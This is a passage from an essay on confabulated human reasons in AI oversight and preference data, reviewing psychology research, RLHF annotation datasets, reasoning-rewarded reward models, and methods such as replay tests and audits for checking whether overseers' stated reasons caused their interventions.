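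Hwang and colleagues also describe two earlier methods that asked people about features directly. In 2018, Chandrayee Basu and colleagues added such questions to ordinary comparisons, and in 2024 Andi Peng and colleagues asked people which features mattered and which option was better on each. Both methods need engineers to define the features in advance, so an overseer who reacted to something missing from the list would have to name something else, much like a doctor whose override menu lacks the right option.

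### Useful reasons and true reasons

Human explanations have a more mixed record than computer-generated ones. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal built an artificial task whose explanations contained information that was very hard to infer from the examples. A model that could look up relevant explanations solved over 95% of cases, while models without them stayed below 65%. The same method brought no improvement on three existing language datasets with human explanations. Hase and Bansal suggest that for some tasks, human explanations may contain only information that a language model has already learned or can infer. They tested whether explanations helped the model, so an accurate explanation could fail the test because it was redundant.

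In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023), Bingsheng Yao and colleagues judged the quality of explanations in five datasets by how much they helped or harmed two language models, both in training and when the models made predictions. This is a sensible measure for someone deciding whether to pay for explanations, but it can't detect confabulation. Training a car on the reason "The car was going too fast" might reduce accidents even if speed had nothing to do with why the person braked, because slower cars stop sooner. "I heard children" might be true but useless to a car without a microphone.

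### Written justifications for choosing an answer

The largest collections of stated human reasons used to train AI come from people who compare chatbot answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues released 7,118 comparisons with written justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The researchers trained some versions of a language model to write a justification before its verdict and another to give only the verdict. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known correct answers.

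| The model learned to produce | Overall score | Hard chat comparisons | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full justification and a verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| A verdict only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |

The researchers suspect that the model is better at working out for itself why one answer is preferable than at learning this from human explanations. They also warn that the dataset was small and the justifications free-form. The results are weak evidence that confabulation lowered the scores. Most of the loss was in maths and code, which the training data were not designed to cover, and justifications helped on the hard chat comparisons, which most resembled the training data.

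The researchers discarded the 7.6% of justifications that never stated which answer was better. For a smaller set with one justification per pair of answers, they chose a writer whose verdict matched the group's overall verdict. Neither step tests whether the stated reason influenced the writer's choice.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people, each with a justification of one or two sentences. Quality control again relied on agreement about the verdict. The project kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the pair if those still differed too much. Agreement in the final data therefore looks high partly because the filtering removed disagreement. In the 2024 dataset, the same kind of filtering raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect.

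Agreement about the reasons themselves wouldn't prove them true either. In Nisbett and Bellows's study of the job applicant, readers and observers gave very similar accounts of what had influenced the readers, and for most of the judgements those accounts were wrong.

The justifications may also leave out influences that don't sound respectable. When a language model classified the justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, only 5.9% discussed style, such as whether an answer was friendly or engaging, and 1.4% discussed whether it matched the prompt's writing style or, more rarely, agreed with the user's views. Earlier research had found that such qualities strongly influence people's choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* attributes the low figures to its instructions, which told annotators to prioritize factual correctness and following the prompt. That may be right, but the instructions also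 gave annotators an approved list of reasons to cite, so someone who chose an answer because it was friendly could easily have cited its accuracy instead.

The order of the answers may also have influenced annotators without their saying so. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, similar to the shoppers' preference for the stockings on the right. However, stronger chatbots may have written more of the second answers, and the later dataset shows almost no such preference. The researchers reduced any effect of order by adding a copy of each pair with the answers reversed. They didn't need to ask annotators whether order had influenced them, because they could change the order themselves.

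### Models rewarded for giving human reasons

A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers before choosing between them. With only two possible verdicts, it can easily be right for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with those of the HelpSteer3 annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct verdict with a flawed critique 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%, and a much smaller open model 44%. This was rare in mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right number by faulty reasoning. All three models are old by late 2026 standards, but a model choosing between two answers can still guess correctly.

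Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. According to *R-Align* (2026), such training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%. But the share of its correct verdicts with reasons that didn't match the human ones rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. As a result, the model got both the verdict and the reason right in 40.1% of cases, down from 44.5%.

Several teams now train models with rewards for giving the human's reasons as well as the verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split each HelpSteer3 justification into separate points and used a language model to count how many a critique contained. In one comparison of advertising slogans, the human expert made four points, among them that one answer broke a 100-character limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 matched three. The smaller o3-mini reached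 the same verdict but matched none, partly because it relied on the other answer's heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

The training reward is a score for matching human reasons, multiplied by 1 if the verdict is correct or 0 if it is wrong. A correct verdict with no matching reasons therefore receives no reward. Agreement with human reasons reached 37%, compared with 25% for training on verdicts alone. The model also scored about 3 points higher on one benchmark and 7 points higher on another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a less strict method, which adds a bonus for a good critique to the reward for a correct verdict. This method also outperformed training on verdicts alone.

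The slogan example involves three claims. The first is that the answer exceeded 100 characters, which anyone can check by counting. The second is that its length made the expert prefer the other answer. The third is that a reward model improves by learning to mention length. These experiments give good evidence for claims of the third kind and a little for claims of the first. In a sample of 49 model critiques labelled as correct or incorrect, the best model identified the correct ones 92% of the time when it compared their core points with the human critique, and 73% of the time when it had no human critique. This suggests that the human critiques were often right about the answers.

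None of this tests whether the reasons caused the choices. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls the human points "ground truth", but its manual check of 93 cases only confirmed that the lists reflected what the annotators had written. An annotator might pick an answer because it reads well, notice the broken limit while writing the justification, and cite that. The reason would still teach a reward model to check limits, which helps on a benchmark where one answer really is worse. It would be misleading only as evidence of why the annotator chose that answer.

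### When there may be no preference to explain

Sometimes a stated reason may be wrong because the person had no preference. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should ask whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question at different times.

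Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer. A genuine preference is fairly stable. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because they were asked. A constructed preference is one people form on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact arises when people misread the task or understand a word like "helpful" differently.

The researchers' most vivid evidence comes from people who rated the same thing more than once. One person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of 44 such discrepancies (57%) as non-attitudes. They had picked these 44 cases for their large differences, so the percentage does not estimate how common non-attitudes are.

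In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues also used these data, and identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a differently worded version 0.

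The paper reports that removing the more inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of the 150 requests, but the details in its appendix support a smaller number. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). Those percentages add up to 18.6%. If the reported figure is that sum, removing the inconsistent raters flips about one verdict in nine.

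That is still a lot, but PluriHarms is unusually hard. Its requests were deliberately chosen to be borderline, and 64% of them fall in the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale, so a small shift in ratings could easily change the majority. A flipped verdict also doesn't show which of the two verdicts was right.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child safety, with the variation in a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every child safety request between 90 and 95 will usually look more consistent than someone who gives a mild request 20 and a dangerous one 95, even though the second person may be judging more carefully. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

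Even so, the argument points to a gap in the error table, which covers only decisions that have a cause worth learning. Suppose 20 of an annotator's 100 choices are arbitrary, and the annotator explains all 20 by saying that the chosen answer was more accurate. Those reasons contain no information about accuracy. The table would need another row for choices with no real preference behind them.

Overseers probably make fewer arbitrary decisions than annotators, because annotators have to choose something, while a driver overseeing a car can leave it alone. The risk of arbitrary decisions is greater when an overseer must approve or reject every action a robot proposes.

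Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions to see whether people answer consistently, but they acknowledge that this won't expose someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Repeating questions could also miss the errors in the braking example. Drivers might say "speed" in half of the pedestrian cases because half of the drivers always say it. If so, every driver would pass a consistency test, and the car would still learn the wrong ranking.

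## Whether an agent should learn the cause or the stated reason

Calling a confabulated reason an error assumes that the agent should have learned the actual cause, which is often but not always true. If a driver braked because children were shouting, a car that learns only about speed won't learn to respond to the children. But actual causes also include tiredness, irritation and prejudice. The bail judges who released fewer people after an unrelated violent crime were responding to a real cause, but nobody would want a computer to learn it. If a judge had cited a defendant's long record, that might have been a better rule for future decisions even though it explained this one less accurately.

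Whether an agent should learn the cause or the stated reason depends partly on what the agent is for. An agent that has to predict when its overseer will step in should learn the actual cause. If a driver brakes more often at the end of a long shift, the agent should use the length of the shift in its prediction. An agent that has to decide how to drive needs to learn sound reasons, meaning considerations that really bear on whether to brake. A child about to run into the road and a bad mood both make a driver more likely to brake, but only the child is a sound reason to. A robot that treats every takeover as correct will learn to imitate the braking caused by bad moods as well as the skilled braking.

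### How an invented reason can be useful

Psychologists have usually treated rationalization as a kind of self-protection. According to *When Rituals Fail*, early psychoanalysts saw it as an unconscious defence of the ego, and Leon Festinger later attributed it to the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions clash. Cushman asks why people would have evolved to invent reasons and then believe them.

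His argument starts from the fact that people act from instinct, habit and social norms as well as by weighing beliefs and desires. These three influences move people without any calculation of what the action will achieve. But natural selection shaped the instincts, reward and punishment shaped the habits, and cultural evolution shaped the norms, so the influences contain information that the person's reasoning lacks, and the resulting actions tend to suit the circumstances even when the person has no idea why.

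Rationalization makes that information usable. Someone who recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that many snakes are venomous, can ask what would make recoiling sensible and conclude that snakes are dangerous. She didn't believe this when she recoiled, so it doesn't explain why she did, but it is a fairly good belief about snakes. Cushman calls it a "useful fiction". A belief also applies more widely than a reflex or a taboo. In Fiji, a taboo forbids women to eat certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. A mother who merely follows the taboo avoids the seafood herself, but one who infers that it is dangerous will also keep it from her baby and from sick people.

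Many beliefs would fit the same action. If snakes shot crossbows, that would explain recoiling too. Cushman suggests that people approximate Bayes' rule, which combines how well an explanation fits with how plausible it was beforehand:

P(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *d*, *b*) × P(*d*, *b*)

Here *a* is the action, and *d* and *b* are the desires and beliefs that might explain it. Suppose a driver always slows down beside parked vans and doesn't know why. The belief that vans hide pedestrians might make slowing down 80% likely and have a prior probability of 30%, for a product of 0.24. The belief that vans explode might make it 90% likely but have a prior probability of one in a thousand, for a product of 0.0009. The first explanation is therefore about 270 times as probable as the second.

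Engineers use the same mathematics in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. On Cushman's account, overseers who make up a reason are inferring their own goals from their own behaviour in roughly the same way. "Someone could step out from behind the van" may then be a better lesson for the car than the habit, because it also applies to buses and hedges.

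### The objections and Cushman's reply

Several of the 26 commentaries published with Cushman's article question whether the underlying behaviour is worth learning from. Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg point out that people can correct their habits only where they get enough feedback. They give driving to work as a task that provides it and saving for retirement as one that doesn't. Supervising an automated car falls somewhere between. Drivers have years of practice, but one who brakes early seldom finds out whether the car would have hit anything, so needless braking can become a habit as easily as necessary braking.

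Prejudice is a more serious problem. Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann describe research in which people with negative automatic associations about overweight people were more likely to favour charging overweight employees higher insurance premiums, but justified this by cost rather than by their views about weight. In another experiment, the race of the victims in a moral dilemma affected which general principle people endorsed. They then applied that principle to a second dilemma, in which the victims were of a different race. An invented reason can therefore extend the effect of a bias to cases that the bias alone would not have affected.

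Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, raise what amounts to a double-counting problem. Suppose habit leads someone to walk the dog along the road instead of the river, and he concludes that the river path must be dangerous. The next day, both the habit and the new fear steer him away from the river. If he rationalizes his choice again, the fear has to grow, and he may end up terrified of the path without having learned anything new about it.

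An agent that trains on both an intervention and the reason the overseer inferred from it could count the same evidence twice. Suppose a car initially assigns a 50% probability to a street being dangerous, and the driver is three times as likely to brake there if the street is dangerous as if it is safe. When the driver brakes, the probability of danger rises to 75%. If she then says "that street is dangerous", but inferred this only from her own braking, the probability should stay at 75%. Treating her statement as separate evidence of equal strength would raise it to 90%.

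Other critics doubt that people rationalize as much as Cushman supposes. One of his main examples is an experiment that tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, notes that the trick changed their ratings by only about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer went back to the Fijian study and found that most of the mothers already believed the forbidden foods could harm their babies. Some may once have reached that belief by rationalizing, but the study doesn't show that they did.

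Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization as representational exchange*, replied that the holiday experiment was bound to have a small effect because the experimenters had assigned the supposed choices at random, so people could learn nothing from them. He also accepted a distinction between self-serving rationalization, which makes people look better, and self-benefitting rationalization, which improves their later reasoning. He cited work on logic puzzles, summarized in Wim De Neys's commentary, as evidence that the second kind exists. People who solved a puzzle correctly by intuition often couldn't explain their answer until they had thought about it longer.

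The point about the holiday experiment is fair, but it also makes the experiment weak evidence for Cushman's theory. The distinction between self-serving and self-benefitting reasons is hard to apply to an overseer, because the same sentence could be either, and Cushman allows that one mental mechanism might produce both. He leaves it to future experiments to show how often rationalization improves anyone's reasoning. Engineers can use his argument to justify keeping some invented reasons, but not to decide which ones to keep.

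### Reasons meant for other people

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that moral judgements are mostly quick intuitions, which people justify afterwards. *Motivated explanation* describes evidence that people often stand by a judgement even after an interviewer has shown that all their reasons for it are inadequate, and may say they just know the act is wrong. An agent trained on the reasons people give in such cases would learn arguments that had little to do with the judgement.

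Dahl and Waltzer report evidence against this view in their commentary on Cushman. They and their colleagues interviewed people about pushing one person to his death to save five others, and 81% said it would be wrong. Nearly half of them gave as a reason that the victim was not involved in the situation. In a second study, the victim had tried to kill the five, and only 27% thought pushing him was wrong. So people in the first study had cited something that did affect their judgements. The test is imperfect because making the victim a would-be murderer changes more than his involvement.

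Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and justify themselves. If so, an overseer's answer to "why did you stop the robot?" will depend on who is asking. Having to justify a choice can also change it. Sacha Altay and Mercier cite an experiment in which having to give reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to, in line with each society's values. An overseer who knows they must fill out a form after every intervention might similarly avoid interventions that are hard to explain.

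Sometimes the justification is also a cause of the action. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel imagine Dana, whose newspaper seller gives her $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he shouldn't be selling newspapers if he can't count, and keeps the money. Self-interest drove her to look for an excuse, but if she hadn't found one, she might have given the money back. Ellis and Schwitzgebel add that if someone refuted her excuse, she would probably look for another. An engineer may see the same pattern in an overseer who complains about a robot's speed, gets a slower robot, and then stops it just as often, giving a different reason.

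The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that people have any special way of observing their own beliefs. According to Neil Levy's commentary, he thinks they work out what they believe in the same way they work out what others believe. One piece of evidence comes from experiments in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Writers who were merely asked to do so shifted their reported beliefs towards the essay, while those who were paid did not. Payment was enough to explain the essay, so the paid writers didn't need to infer that they believed it. If Carruthers is right, a candid overseer may have no better explanation to offer, even when pressed by an interviewer. Morris and colleagues' comparison with matched observers doesn't settle whether he is right.

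Bortolotti sees both drawbacks and benefits in confabulation. It can leave people with false beliefs about the world, as when Roberto and Swati both end up believing that their stockings are the brightest. But offering an explanation, even an ungrounded one, can help people see themselves as competent agents and opens their choices to discussion. If a driver says "the car was too fast", a colleague can dispute that, which they couldn't do with "I just felt like braking". The learning agent benefits only if someone has that discussion before the reason goes into its training data.

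### Four drivers who brake

The cause of an intervention and the stated reason for it can each be sound or unsound, which gives four cases. Each is illustrated here by an imaginary driver overseeing an automated car.

| | Sound stated reason | Unsound stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound cause** | The driver reacts, without realizing it, to a cyclist glancing over her shoulder before she swerves. "Cyclists need more room than that." | The driver hears an ambulance approaching a junction and stops at a green light. "The light was about to change." |
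| **Unsound cause** | The driver is irritable after an argument and brakes behind a van. "It was following too closely." | The driver distrusts teenagers in hoods and brakes beside one waiting for a bus. "He was about to step out." |

The car should learn to leave cyclists more room, which is good advice even if distance isn't what made the driver brake. But the engineers should also keep the video rather than train only on the stated reason. If the driver had earlier let the car pass other cyclists at the same distance, something else about this one made the driver brake, and the camera may have recorded the glance.

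In the van example, the car should learn from the driver's stated reason and ignore his irritation, provided its log confirms that it was following closely. A one-second gap is dangerous whatever his mood. But if he had accepted the same gap all morning, someone has to ask whether his one complaint or his many silent approvals reflect his considered view.

The car should learn neither the cause of the driver's braking, which was the teenager's hood, nor the stated reason, which was that the teenager was about to move. Even if engineers discard the stated reason, a car that copies interventions may learn to brake for hoods, because the hood is visible in the video. Using the stated reason would also teach the car that someone standing still is about to move. Engineers should leave this intervention out of the training data if they can recognize that the stated reason wasn't the cause. One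 sign would be that the driver doesn't brake for other people standing in the same way.

The ambulance is the case in which learning the stated reason does most harm. Let *V* be the value of a lesson to the car, with a sound lesson worth +1 and an unsound one −1. The harm done by learning the reason instead of the cause is then

*V*(cause) − *V*(reason)

This is 0 for the cyclist and the teenager, −2 for the van and +2 for the ambulance. The sizes are arbitrary because some lessons matter more than others. But as long as sound lessons help and unsound ones hurt, the ambulance is the only case in which learning the reason must be worse than learning the cause.

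The siren is hidden from a car without a microphone, so the car can't learn the cause directly. Believing the driver's false reason can still do a lot of harm. Suppose the car reaches 1,000 green lights, and an ambulance is approaching at 10 of them. At 300 of the lights, including 3 of those with an ambulance, the light has been green for so long that it might be about to change. If the car believes the driver's reason, it will stop at all 300. It will give way to 3 ambulances, make 297 needless stops that could each cause a rear-end collision, and drive into the path of the other 7 ambulances. Stopping at 300 lights at random would work just as well on average.

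The car's log contains evidence against the false reason, because the driver let the car pass hundreds of other lights that had been green for a long time. If the car had a microphone, engineers could also learn from the log that the driver stopped for sirens. Without one, they can learn only that the stated reason is wrong. Engineers who accept that reason won't look for a missing sensor, though they might have if the driver had said, "I don't know why I stopped."

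An agent can't tell from the driver's words which case it is in. If the lessons are equally important, learning the stated reason is better on average only when overseers act on a bad motive but give a good reason, as with the van, more often than they act on a good instinct but explain it badly, as with the ambulance. Nobody has measured which is more common. The hospital records include many overrides that reviewers judged appropriate although the chart didn't support the stated reason, which is closer to the ambulance. Tired or prejudiced overseers who know the rulebook would produce more cases like the van.

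### Saying what others want to hear

Learning the stated reason of the driver behind the van makes sense only if he really endorses it. But people may claim to endorse whatever they think others want to hear. Altay and Mercier report that people are less likely to rationalize private actions than public ones. A safety driver whose employer advertises a smooth ride might blame every intervention on jerky steering. A car trained on her reasons would learn the company's priorities instead of her judgement about what is safe.

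Altay and Mercier also argue that giving a reason commits the speaker to it. A driver who says "it was following too closely" implies that he will object to close following in future, and he loses credibility if he doesn't. So even a reason he chose to impress his manager can be informative if he then acts on it. An engineer can ask the driver whether he would want the car to keep the same distance when that makes a delivery late and annoys the manager. If he says yes, and later intervenes accordingly, he probably didn't give the reason only to impress his manager. If he abandons the reason as soon as it becomes inconvenient, the car shouldn't learn it.

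This test can't expose a bad standard that everyone in the company shares. It can also create the endorsement it is supposed to detect. In their commentary on Cushman, Philip Pärnamets, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall report that people who accept a swapped choice and then defend it can change their later choices to match, though some return to their original preference. A driver who has defended "the light was about to change" might come to believe she should stop at lights that have long been green. Her later interventions would then seem to confirm a reason that was false when she first gave it.

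## Collecting and checking an overseer's reasons

Having to explain a choice can change a person's later choices, even when nobody has deceived them. An engineer who doubts an overseer's reasons and asks for more may therefore change the overseer's later choices.

### Side effects of asking why

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams of varying quality, which trained experts had already rated. Half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major. When the students rated the jams, their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 among those who had written about their major and 0.11 among those who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams. In a second experiment, 243 students considered which courses to take, and those who analysed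 their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons focuses people on the wrong criteria. For instance, a jam's chunkiness is easy to describe but may have little to do with how much someone enjoys it.

*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader excerpt from a book by Newell and Shanks, criticises the design because most students tasted all five jams before explaining their opinion of any. They may have confused the flavours and relied on whatever was easiest to name. Five people in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to prove much. It's also unclear why students should like the same jam as an expert.

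A later experiment did not need experts. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), 43 women rated five posters and chose one to take home. Two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous. Beforehand, some of the women wrote reasons for liking or disliking each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Of the women who gave reasons, 64% chose a painting, compared with 95% of the others. About 25 days later, those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the others. The experimenter had told them that nobody would collect their reasons, and threw the pages away, so a wish to look consistent is an unlikely explanation.

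Direct replications of the jam experiment, successful or failed, are hard to find. The best-known replication failures in this area concern a different claim, that people make better complex choices after being distracted. An experiment with almost 400 people found no such benefit.

An overseer who fills in a form after every stop might likewise start to watch for whatever is easiest to write down, such as speed. Trainees may be more prone to this than experienced overseers. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not those of people who knew a lot.

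### When people explain a false answer

A false belief about a past choice can also affect later ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 people and then showed them the same pairs of faces again. When people had received the face they chose, they picked it again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they picked their original choice only 56.6% of the time. The figure was 43.8% for swaps they had missed and 82.5% for swaps they had noticed. Weak preferences may explain part of the gap between missed and noticed swaps, since people who barely prefer one face are more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds. The comparison between 93.3% and 56.6% avoids this problem because it includes every swap, noticed or not.

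In a second experiment, some people looked at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, and 78.3% of their later choices still matched the original ones. Among people whose choices were swapped, only about 62% matched, so a longer look at the face doesn't explain the whole effect. Everyone who experienced a swap also had to explain the supposed choice, and Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of believing one chose a face from the effect of giving reasons for it.

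Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, did separate them. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out and confirmed the displayed answers, and the other half also explained them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more about a week later. The table shows how far their ratings had moved towards the false answers, combining estimates from both experiments.

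| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and confirmed it | 19.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Accepted the false answer and explained it | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected the false answer | 3 to 4 | Under 2 |

Explaining a false answer they had accepted made people's views shift about 10 points more. During the week, both the people who had explained and those who had not moved back 9 or 10 points, which left the explainers about twice as far from their original view as the others.

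This comparison may be biased because it includes only the answers that people accepted, and having to explain an answer may affect whether they accept it. In the first experiment, people who had to explain corrected 53.3% of the altered answers, compared with 43.6% for the others. The second experiment had a similar gap, though neither gap was statistically significant in the paper's models. The altered answers that explainers still accepted may therefore have concerned issues on which their views were weaker. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, explaining increased the shift by only about 3 points in each experiment, and this difference wasn't significant either. Explaining may help some people see that the answer isn't theirs while pushing the rest further towards it, so that the two effects nearly cancel out.

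Whether the effect lasts may also depend on the topic. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Taya and colleagues in which swapping people's choices between faces changed their preferences at first but had no effect a week later.

Engineers can measure these side effects by asking only a random half of their overseers for reasons. If the two halves then stop the robot in different situations, the questions are probably changing people's behaviour. Splitting by shift instead would need fewer people, but an overseer who spent Monday writing "too fast" may still be thinking about speed on Tuesday, when nobody asks for reasons.

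### A guided interview

Better questions may recover some of what people would otherwise fail to report. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, the 2013 study by Petitmengin and colleagues mentioned earlier, repeated the swapped-choice procedure, but for some choices an expert helped participants describe how they had chosen. In this method, called an elicitation interview, the expert takes someone back through a particular moment and asks what they saw, felt and did, without asking "why?". With this help, participants caught 80% of the swaps. The study concludes that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware with the right guidance.

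The 80% result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. Someone who has just described a choice at length will probably remember it better, and so catch more swaps, whether or not they know what caused it. A long interview may also make people suspect that something unusual is going on. Students in Marchant and colleagues' study caught more swaps after meeting an incompetent researcher, although the encounter gave them no insight into their choices. A fairer comparison would be an equally long interview about something other than how the person chose.

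Skilled questioning also doesn't guarantee a true answer. It helped Klein's fire lieutenant recall useful details, but it led Riley, the naval officer, to report an acceleration that never happened. Because each interview needs an expert, an engineer could use the method for a few puzzling interventions but not for hundreds of stops a week.

### The replay test

A stated reason implies a prediction. If an overseer stopped a car because it was going too fast, they should be less likely to stop it in the same scene at a lower speed. The replay test checks this by showing the overseer the scene again, in a simulator or an edited recording, with the named factor removed.

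Suppose the overseer stops the car on 90% of replays of the original scene. If the rate falls only to 85% when the car is slower, speed made little difference, which counts against speed as the reason. A fall to 20% supports it. A factor that changes the rate by 5 points is still an actual cause, but its effect is too small for it to be the main one.

Telling 85% from 20% doesn't take many replays. If engineers show the edited scene five times and reject the reason when the overseer stops the car at least three times, they will wrongly accept it about 3% of the time when the true rate is 85%, and wrongly reject it about 6% of the time when the true rate is 20%. Smaller differences take far more work. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the original and edited scenes, the number of replays needed for each is roughly

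*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates of stopping. A fall from 90% to 60% takes about 29 replays of each version, and a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680.

Engineers should test other factors as well as the named one. For the safety driver who heard children, a replay that changed only the speed would partly support "it was going too fast" but would not reveal the larger cause. Engineers should also replay the unedited scene. If the recording has no sound, the driver might brake on only 5% of replays, even though nobody removed anything on purpose. The engineers could then infer that something important is missing from their data, though not what it is.

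These calculations treat every replay as a fresh decision, but the overseer will remember the first viewing. If they remember that a child ran into the road, they may brake even when the car is slower, which makes a true reason look false. They may also remember blaming the speed and let the slower car continue to be consistent, in which case a false reason would look true. Waiting a few weeks and mixing the replays with unfamiliar scenes would help, unless the street is easy to recognize. Showing the scene to other people avoids the memory problem, but it tests what would make them brake rather than why the overseer did.

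A more practical plan is to replay each intervention only once and draw conclusions about groups of them. Engineers could take 200 stops that overseers blamed on speed, replay a random 100 unchanged and replay the other 100 with the car slowed down. If the overseers stop the car in 90 of the unchanged scenes and 85 of the slower ones, speed was rarely the main cause. If the counts are 90 and 55, speed may have contributed to every stop, or it may have been the main cause of half of them and irrelevant to the rest.

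Giving a reason may also change what the overseer cares about. In the jam experiment, students' ratings agreed closely with the reasons they had just written, but differed from the ratings of people who hadn't analysed their reasons. An overseer who has said "too fast" might similarly start to care more about speed, and so pass a replay test they would have failed at the time of the intervention. To guard against this, engineers could run some replays before asking for any reasons, removing several likely factors in turn. This takes more replays, because the engineers don't yet know which factor the overseer will name.

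The test also requires realistic editing. Changing only the car's speed is hard, because a slower car reaches the junction later, when the traffic has moved. People in a simulator also know that nobody can get hurt.

Morris and colleagues used a related method in their study of choices between homes, varying the homes' attributes from one choice to the next. But they could change a kitchen's size by editing one entry in a table, and they estimated what mattered to each person from 100 choices instead of testing the reason for a single choice.

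### Cheaper checks

Confabulated reasons look much like others, so the simplest check, reading the reasons and discarding suspicious ones, is unlikely to work well. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson and colleagues, 2006) compared reasons for real and swapped choices by counting words and by using software that measures similarity of meaning, and found very few differences. Wu likewise found that annotators who missed a swap wrote justifications of normal length and took a normal amount of time. Today's language models might notice differences that the 2006 software missed, but a reason can seem plausible and still be false.

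Matched observers, who guess someone's reasons from the same record, provide a more useful baseline. A colleague could read the log of a stop and say why the overseer probably intervened, perhaps for a bonus if correct. Suppose engineers know the true causes of 100 stops, and the overseer names 70 of them correctly while the colleague names 65. Asking the overseer then yields only 5 more correct answers than asking the colleague. This check takes a second person's time, and it is hard to interpret when the true causes are unknown, because the two may agree either because the cause was obvious or because both relied on the same common but mistaken theory.

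An "I don't know" option is very easy to add. It lets people who have no explanation say so instead of inventing one, as Klein's nurses did when they said they relied on intuition. In the earlier example of 100 braking incidents, drivers blamed speed 66 times and were right 36 times. Suppose that with this option, 10 of the 30 drivers who would have wrongly blamed speed say "I don't know", but so do 6 of the 36 who would have been right. The share of "speed" reports that are true then rises from 55% to 60%, but the engineers lose six correct answers.

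The gain could easily be smaller, because the card trick suggested that people who confabulate usually don't feel they are guessing. Busy overseers may also choose the option just to finish the form, so it should take as much effort as any other answer.

Another problem is that the menu itself can suggest an answer. To address this, the overseer can start with free recall, saying in their own words what they noticed just before the stop, and only then see the menu. If someone says "I heard kids" and then chooses "speed", the menu probably lacks the right option. The first answer also has to come quickly, before the memory fades. A voice note would take a few seconds, but someone has to sort the recordings into categories, and people in a hurry may leave nothing useful, like the hospital staff in Riyadh who typed meaningless characters. Free recall also can't recover a cause that the overseer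 never noticed.

### Auditing a sample

All these checks leave some false reasons in the data. To correct for them, engineers need to estimate the error table. They can take a small sample of interventions, establish the causes some other way, such as with microphones in a few cars, and count which reasons the overseers gave for each cause.

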